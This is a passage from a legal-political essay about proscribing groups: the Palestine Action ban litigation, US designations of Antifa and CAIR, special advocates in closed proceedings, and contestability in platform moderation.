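On the third question, Ammori proposed injunctions obtained by the companies, asset freezes and court orders against individual activists, and ordinary prosecutions. The judges replied that companies would have to pay for injunctions themselves, and that orders against individuals would leave the network intact. The government's best argument was probably that prosecution usually follows the damage, whereas a ban lets the police act earlier against recruitment and fundraising. Ammori answered that the police can already arrest people for conspiracy before an attack. The judges thought this inadequate because secret cells hide their plans well. But secret cells can hide their membership too, so a ban may reach open supporters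 more easily than the people who carry out the attacks.

Most of the dispute was about the fourth question. The judges accepted that the ban severely restricted the rights of people who wanted to support the group peacefully. They also accepted that it had a "chilling effect" on a significant number of others, who might avoid lawful pro-Palestinian protests because they feared arrest or misunderstood the law. They took into account how few of the group's actions were terrorist and how unusual it was to ban a group whose main aim was to damage property.

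They balanced this against the group's secrecy, the risk of injury, its attacks on defence suppliers, and the benefit of cutting off its money and recruits. They gave most weight to escalation and future danger, which they thought Cooper was best placed to assess.

The evidence of escalation was substantial but mixed. Analysts had found more frequent and more serious attacks in 2024, and predicted another act of terrorism within twelve months. Police investigations suggested that some members wanted to go further, and the Brize Norton break-in extended the campaign to the armed forces. However, the June 2025 advice listed only three terrorist attacks, the last ten months earlier, and the accompanying assessment described the group's recent tactics, such as blockades, broken windows and spray paint, as typical of it. The judges did not decide whether Brize Norton was terrorism, because they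 thought it showed escalation either way. They also saw secret evidence, which may have supported the prediction better than the public evidence does.

### How much the minister's view should count

| | High Court, February 2026 | Court of Appeal, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a peaceful protest group? | No | No |
| Effect on free speech and assembly | Very significant | Very significant |
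| Activities that count | Acts of terrorism | Everything the group does |
| Extra police powers | Irrelevant under the policy | A reason for the ban |
| Respect for the minister's judgment | Some latitude | A wide margin on all four questions |
| How close was the case? | Difficult | Possibly borderline |
| Result | Ban unlawful | Ban lawful |

Both courts thought the case was close, which is when deference matters most. The Court of Appeal said that Cooper's decision may have been borderline, but this did not reduce the respect it deserved, even if she could have decided the other way. The government formally had the burden of showing that the ban was proportionate, but an undecided judge who defers to the minister will uphold the ban, so wide deference moves part of the burden to the challenger.

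Deference may not explain the whole reversal. The Court of Appeal also counted the extra police powers in the government's favour and considered the group's non-terrorist activities, and both changes helped Cooper. We can't tell whether she would have won on deference alone.

The judges gave two reasons for deferring to her. One was that she had advice from experts who follow such groups and see secret intelligence. That is a good reason to respect a forecast of future attacks, but a weaker one to accept her view of how much free speech the country should give up to prevent them. The judges agreed that she had no special ability to assess the ban's effect on individuals.

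The other reason for deference was that the Home Secretary answers to the public for its safety. Amnesty International and Liberty, which intervened in the case, objected that Parliament had barely examined the ban. The judges replied that they owed deference to the minister, to whom Parliament had given the power. That may be sound law, but accountability to a majority does little to protect an unpopular minority. Palestine Action also accused the government of complicity in Israel's actions, so Cooper was judging a critic of her own government. Anyone deciding whether to exclude a value system could have a similar conflict of interest, and would then deserve less deference than a neutral expert.

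### No hearing before the ban

Ammori also argued that Cooper should have told the group roughly what she told Parliament and considered its reply before going ahead with the ban. Ammori relied on the Bank Mellat case, in which the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have heard from the bank before cutting it off from British finance.

Both courts rejected the argument that the minister had a duty to consult before imposing the ban. The High Court reasoned that a warning might lead a terrorist group to bring forward an attack, and that the minister might have no evidence she could safely disclose. It might also be unclear whom to consult; Ammori said she was a co-founder but not the leader. The Court of Appeal held that the Act implicitly rules out a duty to consult, and noted that nobody seemed to have suggested one in 25 years and about 100 orders.

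These reasons are strong for a secret armed group abroad. They are weaker for Palestine Action, which had a website and a spokesperson and learned of the ban twelve days before it took effect. The High Court wanted one clear rule for every group. Such a rule could still require a hearing unless the minister shows that a warning would be dangerous, although ministers would probably claim this often.

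The Court of Appeal also inferred from the delisting procedure that Parliament had deliberately chosen not to require a hearing before a group is banned. Yet in October 2025 the same court had held that delisting was not meant for challenging the original decision. A group can therefore properly contest that decision only through judicial review, where judges may defer widely to a minister who has heard only one side.

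### When support is a crime

Belonging to a banned group, or inviting support for it, carries up to 14 years in prison. Displaying something that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. Police reportedly arrested more than 500 people at one London protest on 9 August 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Palestine Action, Proscription and Proportionality* (2025). One man arrested that day was wearing a T-shirt that read "Plasticine Action" and showed a cartoon character, according to Prospect's *What the Palestine Action proscription tells us about UK terrorism law* (2025). By June 2026, more than 700 cases were pending in the criminal courts of England and Wales.

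Most of those arrested early on had held signs saying that they opposed genocide and supported Palestine Action. Both courts gave these arrests little weight as evidence of the ban's harm, because the protesters knew or should have known that they were expressing support for a banned group. But both courts rejected the government's broader argument that the right to free speech did not cover any support for the group. The High Court pointed out that the government could not rely on the ban to show that supporters had no protected rights when the ban's lawfulness was the question in dispute.

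People may still argue for lifting the ban. Police guidance from August 2025 says that disagreeing with it, or giving money to the legal challenge, does not count as supporting the group. But the best argument against a ban is often a defence of the group. Someone who says in public that Palestine Action's members are conscientious people trying to stop a genocide is arguing that the government has misjudged them, but could be committing a crime if they are reckless about whether their words encourage a listener to support the group.

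The High Court accepted that this could cause "genuine problems" for campaigning organisations and that people close to the group might censor themselves. It also noted Ammori's fear that nobody would invite her to speak. The ban could also affect the evidence. Both courts criticised Ammori for saying so little about the group's membership and structure, and thought this was deliberate. They may have been right, but a witness who described a continuing role in the group would have been admitting to a crime. A procedure for excluding value systems would need to protect people who speak in the respondent's favour, both in the hearing and in public. Otherwise, the decider would hear mostly from the respondent's opponents.

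### The Supreme Court

Ammori obtained permission to appeal in July 2026, and five Supreme Court justices heard the case on 4 and 5 November. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports that the court was told of more than 3,000 arrests since the ban, and that police arrested another 27 people outside the building on the first day.

Ammori's barrister, Raza Husain, argued that the group's aims were in line with liberal democratic values and stressed that only three of its 385 actions counted as terrorism. James Eadie, for the government, replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life, and that the Court of Appeal had made no legal error.

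Jewish organisations intervened on both sides. The Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. The Jewish Bloc, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, said that accusing Palestine Action of targeting Jews was a misrepresentation that confused opposition to Israel with antisemitism.

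The justices heard further argument in private and reserved judgment. They do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

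## Domestic terrorist labels in the United States without a statutory procedure

The British ban on Palestine Action at least rests on an Act of Parliament that sets a test and provides an appeal. The United States has a comparable statute for foreign groups, which it used against the People's Mojahedin, but no federal statute for domestic ones. In September 2025 President Donald Trump nevertheless declared Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", a domestic terrorist organisation. Texas and Florida soon labelled an American Muslim civil rights group a terrorist organisation.

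### Why there is no federal list of domestic groups

Federal law defines domestic terrorism, roughly, as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government, and that happen mainly inside the country. But the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding and Conceptualizing Domestic Terrorism* explains that the government does not officially apply the term to groups, and that no federal law makes domestic terrorism a separate crime. Someone who burns down a building for political reasons, for example, faces a charge of arson.

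The main obstacle to a list of domestic terrorist groups is the First Amendment, which protects free speech and, as the courts read it, freedom of association. The government can punish people for belonging to a group only if they know about its illegal aims and intend to further them. A listing statute covers more conduct, because it can criminalize even peaceful help to a listed group. The Supreme Court accepted this for foreign groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but added that it was not suggesting Congress could do the same to domestic ones.

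Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Connecticut Public (2025) that Congress had refused for decades to pass a domestic listing law because of such concerns. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2019 that the bureau investigates violence and not ideology. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism and the Attack on the U.S. Capitol* reported that the government would not designate groups such as the Proud Boys and was focusing on individuals' violent crimes.

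Having no list of domestic terrorist organizations protects unpopular groups as long as officials respect the reason for not having one. If a president calls a group one anyway, there is no legal test to meet, no deadline for review and no tribunal that can remove the label.

### The Antifa order

Trump signed the order on 22 September 2025. Its published reasons fill one paragraph of the Federal Register's *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (2025). Trump calls Antifa a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that wants to overthrow the government. He accuses it of armed standoffs, organised riots, assaults on immigration officers and doxing (publishing someone's private details so that others will harass them). The paragraph gives no dates and names no member, leader or local group. A separate White House fact sheet did give examples of violence, according to JURIST's *Trump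 designates Antifa as ‘domestic terrorist organization’* (2025).

The order's direct legal effect is small. It directs federal agencies to use their existing powers against illegal operations by Antifa or anyone claiming to act for it, and to investigate and prosecute those who fund such operations. It does not freeze any assets or make membership a crime, and the federal crime of supporting a listed terrorist organisation still covers only support for foreign groups. Luke Baumgartner, who studies extremism at George Washington University, told CBS News that he knew of no legal mechanism for the designation, but that the administration could make Antifa a higher priority, which could lead to more investigations and arrests.

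### The administration's account of organised violence

Three days later Trump signed a longer memorandum, NSPM-7, published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). In it he lists the killings of the activist Charlie Kirk and a healthcare executive, an attempt to kill Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh, two attempts to kill Trump himself, and a shooting the day before at an immigration facility in Dallas. He also says that attacks on immigration officers rose by more than 1,000% from the same period a year earlier.

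Trump argues that these incidents belong to organised campaigns that dehumanise their targets, then publish their addresses, and finally move on to violence, with "anti-fascism" as the rallying cry.

The violence was serious, and officials have good reason to look for the people who plan or finance it. But the memorandum offers little evidence that the attacks belong to one campaign. It gives no absolute numbers for the attacks on officers, so a reader cannot tell whether they rose from 10 to 110 or from 100 to 1,100. It links Kirk's alleged killer to anti-fascism through words engraved on the bullets, which may show that the killer shared an outlook but not that anyone gave an order. The administration could reply that an outlook can encourage murder without orders. That may be true, but it is a different accusation from running a terrorist organisation and needs different evidence.

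The memorandum has more practical consequences than the order. It directs FBI-led task forces to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for political violence, along with those who fund them. The Treasury must trace the money, and the tax authority must ensure that no tax-exempt body is financing political violence. The Attorney General must identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs that violent groups share. Trump's list of common threads includes anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility towards people with traditional views on family and religion. Many law-abiding people hold one or more of these views, so investigators who use them as warning signs will sometimes be investigating ideology.

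The Attorney General may also recommend designating any group "whose members are engaged in" domestic terrorism, and must send the president a list of such groups. Read literally, that wording could cover a group whose members committed crimes without its knowledge. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is stricter about attributing members' views to a party. The memorandum does not require anyone to notify a group, hear its reply, meet a standard of proof or consider taking it off the list.

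Both documents end with a clause saying they create no enforceable right. Such clauses are routine in presidential orders and do not block a claim under the Constitution. Neither document provides a way to contest the Antifa label, so anyone who wants to contest it has to bring a constitutional claim.

### Who could answer for Antifa?

To sue in a federal court, a person or group needs standing, which means showing that they have suffered an actual injury, that the defendant caused it and that a court order would probably remedy it. It is hard to see who could show this on behalf of Antifa. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Michigan Public (2025) that Antifa is a loosely organised movement, not a particular organisation. A House Republican Policy Committee memo on Trump's order quotes the Congressional Research Service, which similarly describes Antifa as independent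 groups and individuals who think alike.

Antifa therefore raises the same difficulty as an outlook does, because an official would have nowhere to send a notice and nobody could instruct a lawyer for the whole movement. If one local group won a case, it would be unclear whether the decision covered the others.

Individuals who challenged the label while claiming to speak for Antifa would also risk an investigation, because the order covers anyone claiming to act on its behalf. People who deny any connection with Antifa would struggle to show that the label has injured them.

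Trump explains Antifa's lack of visible leaders by saying that it uses "elaborate means" to hide its operatives and funding. Some groups do this, as Palestine Action's manual on secret cells shows. But if the absence of visible leaders counts as evidence that they are hiding, the accusation becomes almost impossible to disprove. The accuser should have to produce some positive evidence of common direction, such as payments, instructions or joint training.

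Courts can still examine parts of the accusation. A person charged with assaulting an officer can deny the assault, and a charity that loses its tax exemption can deny having paid for violence. But judges would decide these cases based on what that person or charity did, and could do so without considering whether Antifa is a terrorist organisation, or an organisation at all.

This is a strong reason to prefer charges against individuals and identifiable groups whenever such charges would be enough. If an accuser needs a judgment on the whole movement, someone has to be appointed to defend it.

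### The Attorney General's list of subversive groups

The nearest precedent dates from 1947, when President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. Attorney General Tom Clark drew up a list of organisations he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Officials could treat membership of a listed group, or "sympathetic association" with it, as evidence of disloyalty. The groups received no hearing before Clark listed them.

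One of them, the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, raised money for refugees from Franco's Spain. It sued, saying that it had lost donations, meeting places and its tax exemption because of the listing. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the committee and two other organisations. Clark, by then a justice, took no part.

The five justices in the majority each wrote an opinion. Justice Harold Burton ruled narrowly. The government had asked the courts to dismiss the case without a trial, so it had to accept, for the sake of argument, the committee's claim to be a charity. On that assumption, Burton found that the listing was arbitrary and that Truman's order did not authorise it. Justice Felix Frankfurter went further. He reasoned that "self-righteousness gives too slender an assurance of rightness" and held that the government must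 therefore give a group notice and a chance to reply before condemning it.

Justice Stanley Reed, dissenting, thought that the list did not punish anyone or deprive the groups of any legal right. Defenders of the Antifa order could make the same argument about it. The committee's experience is a good answer to that argument, because donors and landlords may avoid a group that the government has called subversive even if no law requires them to.

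The committee stayed on the list despite its victory. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower court, and the government kept using the list. In 1953, the Justice Department introduced a procedure for contesting a listing. It stopped adding groups in the mid-1950s, but President Richard Nixon did not abolish the list until 1974, long after the committee had dissolved.

McGrath would probably help a charity or local group that a president designated under NSPM-7, because the group could show the same kinds of loss as the Refugee Committee. It would help Antifa as a whole much less. The Committee had officers, accounts and a tax exemption to lose, so it was clear who was suing and what the listing had done to them.

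### Texas: a label that may end with an election

The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) is a civil rights organisation with headquarters in Washington and chapters in many states, which makes it much easier to find than Antifa. It has prominently defended pro-Palestinian protesters, and according to The Texas Tribune (2026) this made it a target of pro-Israel Republican officials.

On 18 November 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, designated CAIR and the Muslim Brotherhood as foreign terrorist and transnational criminal organisations under state law. The designation exposed people who helped CAIR to heavier civil penalties.

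CAIR's Dallas-Fort Worth and Austin chapters sued over the designation. HPPR's *'Terrorist' designation doesn't apply to local CAIR chapters* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, replied that it did not apply to them. If Paxton was right, the chapters had no designation of their own to contest, although donors might still think it covered them. An accuser can therefore avoid a challenge from people affected by a label, even after they have sued, by defining its target narrowly. In February 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

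Paxton had also sued to ban CAIR from Texas. His office dropped that case on 16 November 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections (Nguyen, 2026, *Ken Paxton drops lawsuit seeking to ban CAIR from Texas*). The next day, Rowe (2026) reported in *CAIR Action Texas praises Gina Hinojosa’s pledge to lift Texas terrorist designation* that Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had pledged to rescind the designation. The designation may therefore end because voters changed the government, without any finding on whether CAIR deserved it.

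### Florida: from an order to a statute

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida designated CAIR by executive order on 8 December 2025. The order barred state and local bodies from giving contracts, jobs, money or other benefits to CAIR or to anyone known to have provided it with material support.

CAIR sued a week later, and Judge Mark Walker blocked the order on 4 March 2026. In his decision, which is in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Defendant-Appellant's Appendix* (2026), Walker held that DeSantis was probably violating the First Amendment by threatening third parties with the loss of state benefits. A production company had withdrawn from a podcast with CAIR. The South Florida Muslim Federation had cut ties with CAIR's Florida chapter while saying that it had never seen the chapter do anything resembling terrorism. DeSantis appealed.

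Florida's legislature then created a procedure through a statute that took effect on 1 July. The state's Chief of Domestic Security must find that a group is engaging in terrorist activity that poses an ongoing threat. The governor and the three other elected officials who make up the Cabinet then vote on the designation. The group has 30 days to challenge it in a state court and can petition for removal at any time. Anyone who knowingly gives a designated group material support faces up to 30 years in prison.

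This is more than Antifa or the groups on Clark's original list received. But according to CAIR's *Complaint* (2026), the statute sets no standard of proof, does not specify who bears the burden of proof in court, and lets officials withhold their written findings from the group. Officials have to try to notify a group only if its location is readily discernible and they can deliver the notice safely. A movement like Antifa could therefore lose its right to notice because it is loosely organised.

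CAIR sued on 1 July because DeSantis had announced that he would use the new law against it. It received notice on 18 September and sent written objections a week later. Its lawyer attended the public meeting on 29 September but had no chance to speak. On 1 October a judge dismissed the suit because nobody had yet designated CAIR when it sued, although the governor and Cabinet had voted by the time of the dismissal. CBS News' *DeSantis, Florida Cabinet designate more than 90 groups as terrorist organizations* (2026) puts the total number of groups designated at more than 90. Many of them may already have been on the federal foreign list, which the statute also covers, but the number still makes it doubtful that the officials gave each case much thought.

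CAIR sued again, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Allen Winsor called the scheme novel and perhaps unprecedented but held that novelty did not make it unconstitutional. He granted a limited part of CAIR's request but let the designations take effect. Florida says that CAIR is a front for Hamas and the Muslim Brotherhood, which CAIR denies. Winsor did not have to decide who was right, because the claims concerned the fairness of the procedure and the freedoms of speech and association.

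Winsor also noted that CAIR had chosen not to appeal to the state court. That weakens its complaint somewhat, since an appeal might have tested the accusation itself. Still, an appeal is a poor substitute for a hearing before the vote, especially when DeSantis had announced his intention months earlier and then took part in the decision.

The designations took effect on 5 November and CAIR's Florida chapter shut down the same day, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute and FIRE Urge Court to Block Florida’s Designation*. CAIR appealed at once. The ACLU, which represents CAIR, reports on its case page, *CAIR-Foundation, Inc and CAIR Florida, Inc. v. DeSantis et al*, that a request to suspend the designations during the appeal failed on 10 November. Two days later CAIR asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta for immediate relief. The Knight Institute, which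 supports CAIR, compares the case to Alabama's campaign against the NAACP, the Black civil rights organisation. The NAACP won in the Supreme Court, but only after Alabama had kept it from operating in the state for eight years.

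## Speaking for those who cannot appear

The Council on American-Islamic Relations could at least send a lawyer to the meeting that condemned it, even if the lawyer had no chance to speak. Many outlooks have no one to represent them, because their holders are dead, unborn, not human or, as with Antifa, too loosely connected to choose a spokesperson. Other holders could speak but would risk prosecution, or are not allowed to see the evidence they would have to answer. Britain has used one kind of stand-in, the special advocate, for almost thirty years, and that experience shows fairly well what a stand-in can and can't do.

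### A lawyer without a client

In 1990 the British government detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, and tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. A panel of advisers reviewed his case, but he had no lawyer at the review, received only an outline of the accusations and never learned what the panel advised. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) the European Court of Human Rights found the review inadequate. It pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer questioned the secret witnesses in the suspect's place.

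Parliament copied the idea in 1997, when it set up a special tribunal for such deportations. In 2013 it extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims in the higher courts. Ministers made 37 applications to use them in the year to June 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

The Attorney General, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. The advocate can talk freely with the respondent before reading the closed material. In the closed hearing, the advocate then argues that the government could safely disclose more of this material, or that it does not prove the government's claims. Chamberlain (2026), the judge in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, explains that the advocate represents the respondent's interests but is not responsible to the respondent and takes no instructions.

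After reading the closed material, the advocate needs permission to contact the respondent. The court can give it, and since 2016 the government's lawyers have been able to agree to a message without involving the court. That saves time, but asking them shows them what the defence wants to know. The Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) accepts that the rules should also recognise a confidential channel for some messages.

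### The gist of the case

Suppose a secret report says that the respondent met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 May. The respondent was in hospital that day and could easily prove it with the hospital records, but does not know that the date matters. The advocate has read the report but does not know about the hospital stay.

The European Court dealt with this problem in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without charge. It ruled that a special advocate could do nothing useful unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Some detainees knew enough, because the government had accused them of meeting named suspects at particular times and places. Another knew that the government was suspicious of large sums passing through his bank account, but had never seen the evidence linking the money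 to terrorism. The court found his hearing unfair.

Four months later the House of Lords applied this rule in *AF (No 3)* to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government may keep its sources and much of its evidence secret, but it must disclose the gist of the allegations, even if a judge thinks the suspect could not rebut them. The government later revoked AF's order instead of telling him more.

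The gist requirement does not cover every closed hearing. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer suing over the loss of his security clearance was not automatically entitled to a gist. The government told the latest official review that, as far as it knew, courts had ordered this level of disclosure only in cases about executive action, such as asset freezes. Taking away an outlook's share of resources would resemble an asset freeze much more than an employment dispute.

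"Its adherents are planning violence" would be too vague a gist of the case against an outlook. The accusers would have to say which adherents, roughly when, and which teaching supposedly led them to plan it. But this requirement only helps if there is someone to tell. If an outlook's followers are all dead, nobody can instruct its defender, so the defender should see the whole file.

### What special advocates say about their work

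Special advocates are among the system's strongest critics. In 2012 fifty of them called closed procedures "inherently unfair" and said that the government had not justified extending them, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012). Thirty-three signed a joint submission to the official review of the 2013 Act, saying that the procedure could be less unfair than the alternatives but could never be fair. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduces the submission.

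Some of the advocates' complaints are about the basic design, such as the bar on communication, which covers even purely procedural matters. Others are about neglect. The advocates had no searchable collection of secret judgments, while the government's lawyers had better access to earlier rulings. In Northern Ireland, the advocates had no dedicated place to work on secret documents and no way to get confidential messages cleared.

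The reviewer, a retired judge, Duncan Ouseley, was more favourable. He concluded in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) that the Act was achieving its aims. Before 2013, a court that accepted that evidence was too sensitive to disclose had to ignore it, so a good claim or a good defence could fail. Ouseley's best example is a challenge to British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The campaigners won in the Court of Appeal, and he thought their success depended on secret material that they never saw.

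But his findings also show that special advocates, though they can criticise the government's evidence, seldom offer any of their own. Advocates had called expert witnesses in only one case, and Ouseley knew of none in which an ordinary witness had given evidence for a claimant in a closed hearing. The defender of an outlook would need to call translators, historians and former believers, so a procedure would have to provide for their security clearance in advance.

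Ouseley made 20 recommendations and treated support for the advocates as the most important subject. The government accepted most of the recommendations in 2024, and promised an office in Belfast and a database of secret judgments. The courts' rule committee has since provided for special advocates to file their own position statement.

The government rejected Ouseley's proposal to let special advocates attend settlement talks, even though almost all the damages claims had ended in settlements. It argued that the talks cover only open matters and take place in rooms unsuitable for discussing secrets. The security concern is reasonable, but a claimant must still decide whether to accept an offer without advice from the only person on their side who knows how strong the secret evidence is. Ouseley had suggested that advocates could give general advice through the confidential channel, which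 would at least avoid discussing secrets in unsuitable rooms.

### Who appoints, pays and can punish the advocate

In the early 2000s some detainees refused to deal with their special advocates, because the Attorney General, who appointed the advocates, also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2005 that respondents choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and they nearly always do now. The government told Ouseley that it would like to discourage requests for particular advocates. It also insists on checking every candidate's previous secret cases for knowledge they might accidentally reveal, although Ouseley thought the check need not be automatic. The check has a legitimate purpose, but it gives the government some influence over who will oppose it.

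The state pays the advocates too, and in 2024 it was still using a pay scale from 2001. Their support office has existed since 2006 and is supposed to act independently, but its staff work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents the ministers on the other side. In 2011 the Supreme Court was satisfied that the separation between the office and the rest of the department worked.

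The separation failed badly in January 2026. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She had kept files from a similar case and used them to argue, with some success, that the government should search more widely for documents. On 20 January, while she was out, three officials, including one from her opponents' legal team, went to her chambers, opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

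Lawyers at MI6 had considered reporting Toney to her vetting officer or professional regulator, and one at MI5 had suggested writing to the Attorney General. Chamberlain found no basis for accusing her of anything. He accepted that MI6 had genuine security reasons for wanting the files and that no opposing lawyer had read them, but said the support office should have resisted. The government apologised, and the files went back to her safe in February under a court order.

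Al-Libi had chosen Toney himself, so choice alone did not protect her independence. A defender also needs a budget that the accusers don't control and support staff who work for nobody else. Only the court should be able to discipline or remove a defender for anything done in the case, and it should give reasons, because otherwise the most effective defenders will have the most to fear.

### A judgment, three brothers and the unborn

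American courts sometimes appoint a lawyer to defend a position that no party will defend. In *Terry v. United States* (2021), a man convicted of a minor crack cocaine offence wanted a shorter sentence. The government had opposed him in the lower courts but then changed sides, leaving nobody to defend the judgment against him. The Supreme Court appointed Adam Mortara to defend it, and then unanimously upheld it.

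So a defender whom no party chose can win outright. But Mortara had two advantages that the defender of an outlook might lack. He could see the whole case, and a lower court had already written down the position he was defending, so anyone could check whether he stated it correctly.

Courts also appoint guardians for children and for adults who cannot make their own decisions. A guardian argues for what is best for the person, which may differ from what the person wants. In *Mabon v Mabon* (2005), an English case about where the six children of separated parents should live, a guardian represented all the children. The three eldest, aged 17, 15 and 13, wanted a lawyer who would argue for their own views, and the Court of Appeal allowed it.

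An outlook's defender should argue for what its holders believe and leave the question of their welfare to someone else. A guardian appointed to protect the welfare of a fasting sect's members might conclude that they would be better off without their religion, and so argue for excluding it. The Vatican's *relator pro auctore* has a milder form of this problem, since he has to assess an author's influence as well as defend the text.

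Hungary and Wales have created offices to speak for future generations. Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand documents and take part in court cases about the environment. In 2012, under a new constitution, the office became a deputy's post under the general ombudsman, with weaker powers of its own, and the future generations it represented could not object to the change.

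The Welsh office, which began work in 2016, still exists. Welsh ministers appoint its commissioner, who can review how public bodies take the long term into account and make recommendations. Those bodies must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner can't veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport. The Welsh government abandoned it in 2019, citing cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered.

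Both offices speak for interests that nearly all future people will share, such as a stable climate. That is much easier than speaking for an outlook that only some of them will hold. A future Catholic and a future atheist will both need clean water, but they would want different things from a decision to exclude atheism.

### Who can say that the advocate got it wrong?

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and that others may accept or reject. Elections can support such a claim, but people often make one without being elected. Saward discusses the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, admitted that they had not asked him to, and hoped they were glad he did. Saward holds that the people spoken for should be able to respond, and that their acceptance matters more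 than the audience's.

Special advocates do poorly on this test. The judge can assess their work, but the respondent never sees the closed hearing and can't tell whether the defence was good or bad. The dead, the unborn and animals can't object at all, so their advocate's claim to represent them may go unchallenged however bad it is.

Living adherents can check a defence if they are allowed to see it. One method adapts a test that the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. The defender writes a statement of the outlook, several adherents write their own, and other adherents try to pick out the defender's. If they can't, the defender probably understands the outlook well enough. Adherents disagree among themselves, as Mormons once did about plural marriage, so a defender should be free to present more than one version of the outlook and argue that the charge fits only one.

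For an outlook with no living followers, the best check is probably a second specialist working independently from the same texts. The two may still share the mistakes of their time, just as Benedict XIV's reviewers shared a doctrine. Animals leave no texts, but what they avoid and what they will work to get are useful evidence about their interests, though not about what share of the future they should have.

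Another question is who deserves an advocate. Under a familiar democratic principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that this principle is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose, and what they choose depends on who they are. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everybody.

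Nobody could appoint a lawyer for each of them, so a more practical rule would be to appoint one for any group that the exclusion might seriously harm and that no one present has a motive to defend. This would include people who might adopt the outlook later, even if it has no followers today. In an earlier essay, Goodin suggested that nature is best represented by people who have made its interests their own. Sincere dissenters also did better than role-players in experiments, which is another reason to choose a defender who has some sympathy for the outlook.

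### Does a stand-in only make the result look fair?

Some critics would rather have no advocate than one nobody chose. If the result is already decided, they argue, the advocate only lets the decider claim to have heard both sides. The law reform group JUSTICE took a related position in 2009. It called secret evidence unnecessary and damaging to the courts, and wanted much less of it rather than better special advocates.

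There is some evidence for this objection. Ouseley found no case in which a judge had used the discretion to refuse a closed procedure once its legal conditions were met, and no court had revoked one. The official figures for the year to June 2024 also show no revocations. But special advocates have sometimes made a difference within the procedure. They took part in the appeal that cleared the People's Mojahedin, and Toney's arguments obtained a wider search for documents. Many excluded people also want a special advocate. Most of the survivors and families taking part in the inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing asked for special advocates to represent them in its closed hearings, according to the inquiry's *Ruling on the Applications for the Appointment of Special Advocates*.

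Without an appointed defender, the accusers would usually go ahead unopposed, as they did when the UN Security Council first listed people for sanctions. The objection to appointing a defender is much stronger when the defender cannot complain in public or leave.

In April 2024, 25 special advocates, a majority of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they would take no new cases until the government fixed the system's known defects. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) explains that they did not want to be complicit in a seriously flawed system that nobody was addressing. Ministers generally can't rely on closed material at a hearing unless a special advocate has been appointed, so a refusal by most advocates could keep ministers from using it. The government published its long-delayed response to Ouseley's review the following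 month, but it had already promised one, so the refusal may only have hurried it along. In July, almost all the advocates wrote again to say that they were disappointed with the response (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024).

A refusal like this also hurts respondents who need an experienced lawyer straight away. It would do less harm if the rules specified what happens when a defender says publicly that a proper defence is impossible. They could let the decider impose a temporary restriction if the danger were urgent, but forbid permanent exclusion until someone had been able to defend the outlook properly. The accusers would then have a reason to want the defender to have enough time, money and access to the evidence.

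## Contesting decisions made by algorithms and platforms

A special advocate can spend months on one case. Online platforms, often using software, restrict too many posts and accounts for anyone to appoint a defender for each. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to design decision systems so that affected people can dispute an outcome and have it changed, a property they call contestability.

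### Outcome, rule and purpose

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, a Native American man whose account Facebook suspended under a policy that required real names. He could object to the outcome, because Brown Eyes is his real name, or to the rule, because Facebook's idea of a real name worked badly for Native Americans. He could also object to the purpose, arguing that a social network has no business checking names. An ordinary appeal deals only with the outcome, so it might restore his account but leave the next person with the same problem.

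The holders of a value system facing exclusion could make the same objections. They might say that the accusers had misread a text, that the test for intolerance was biased against them, or that nobody should exclude value systems at all.

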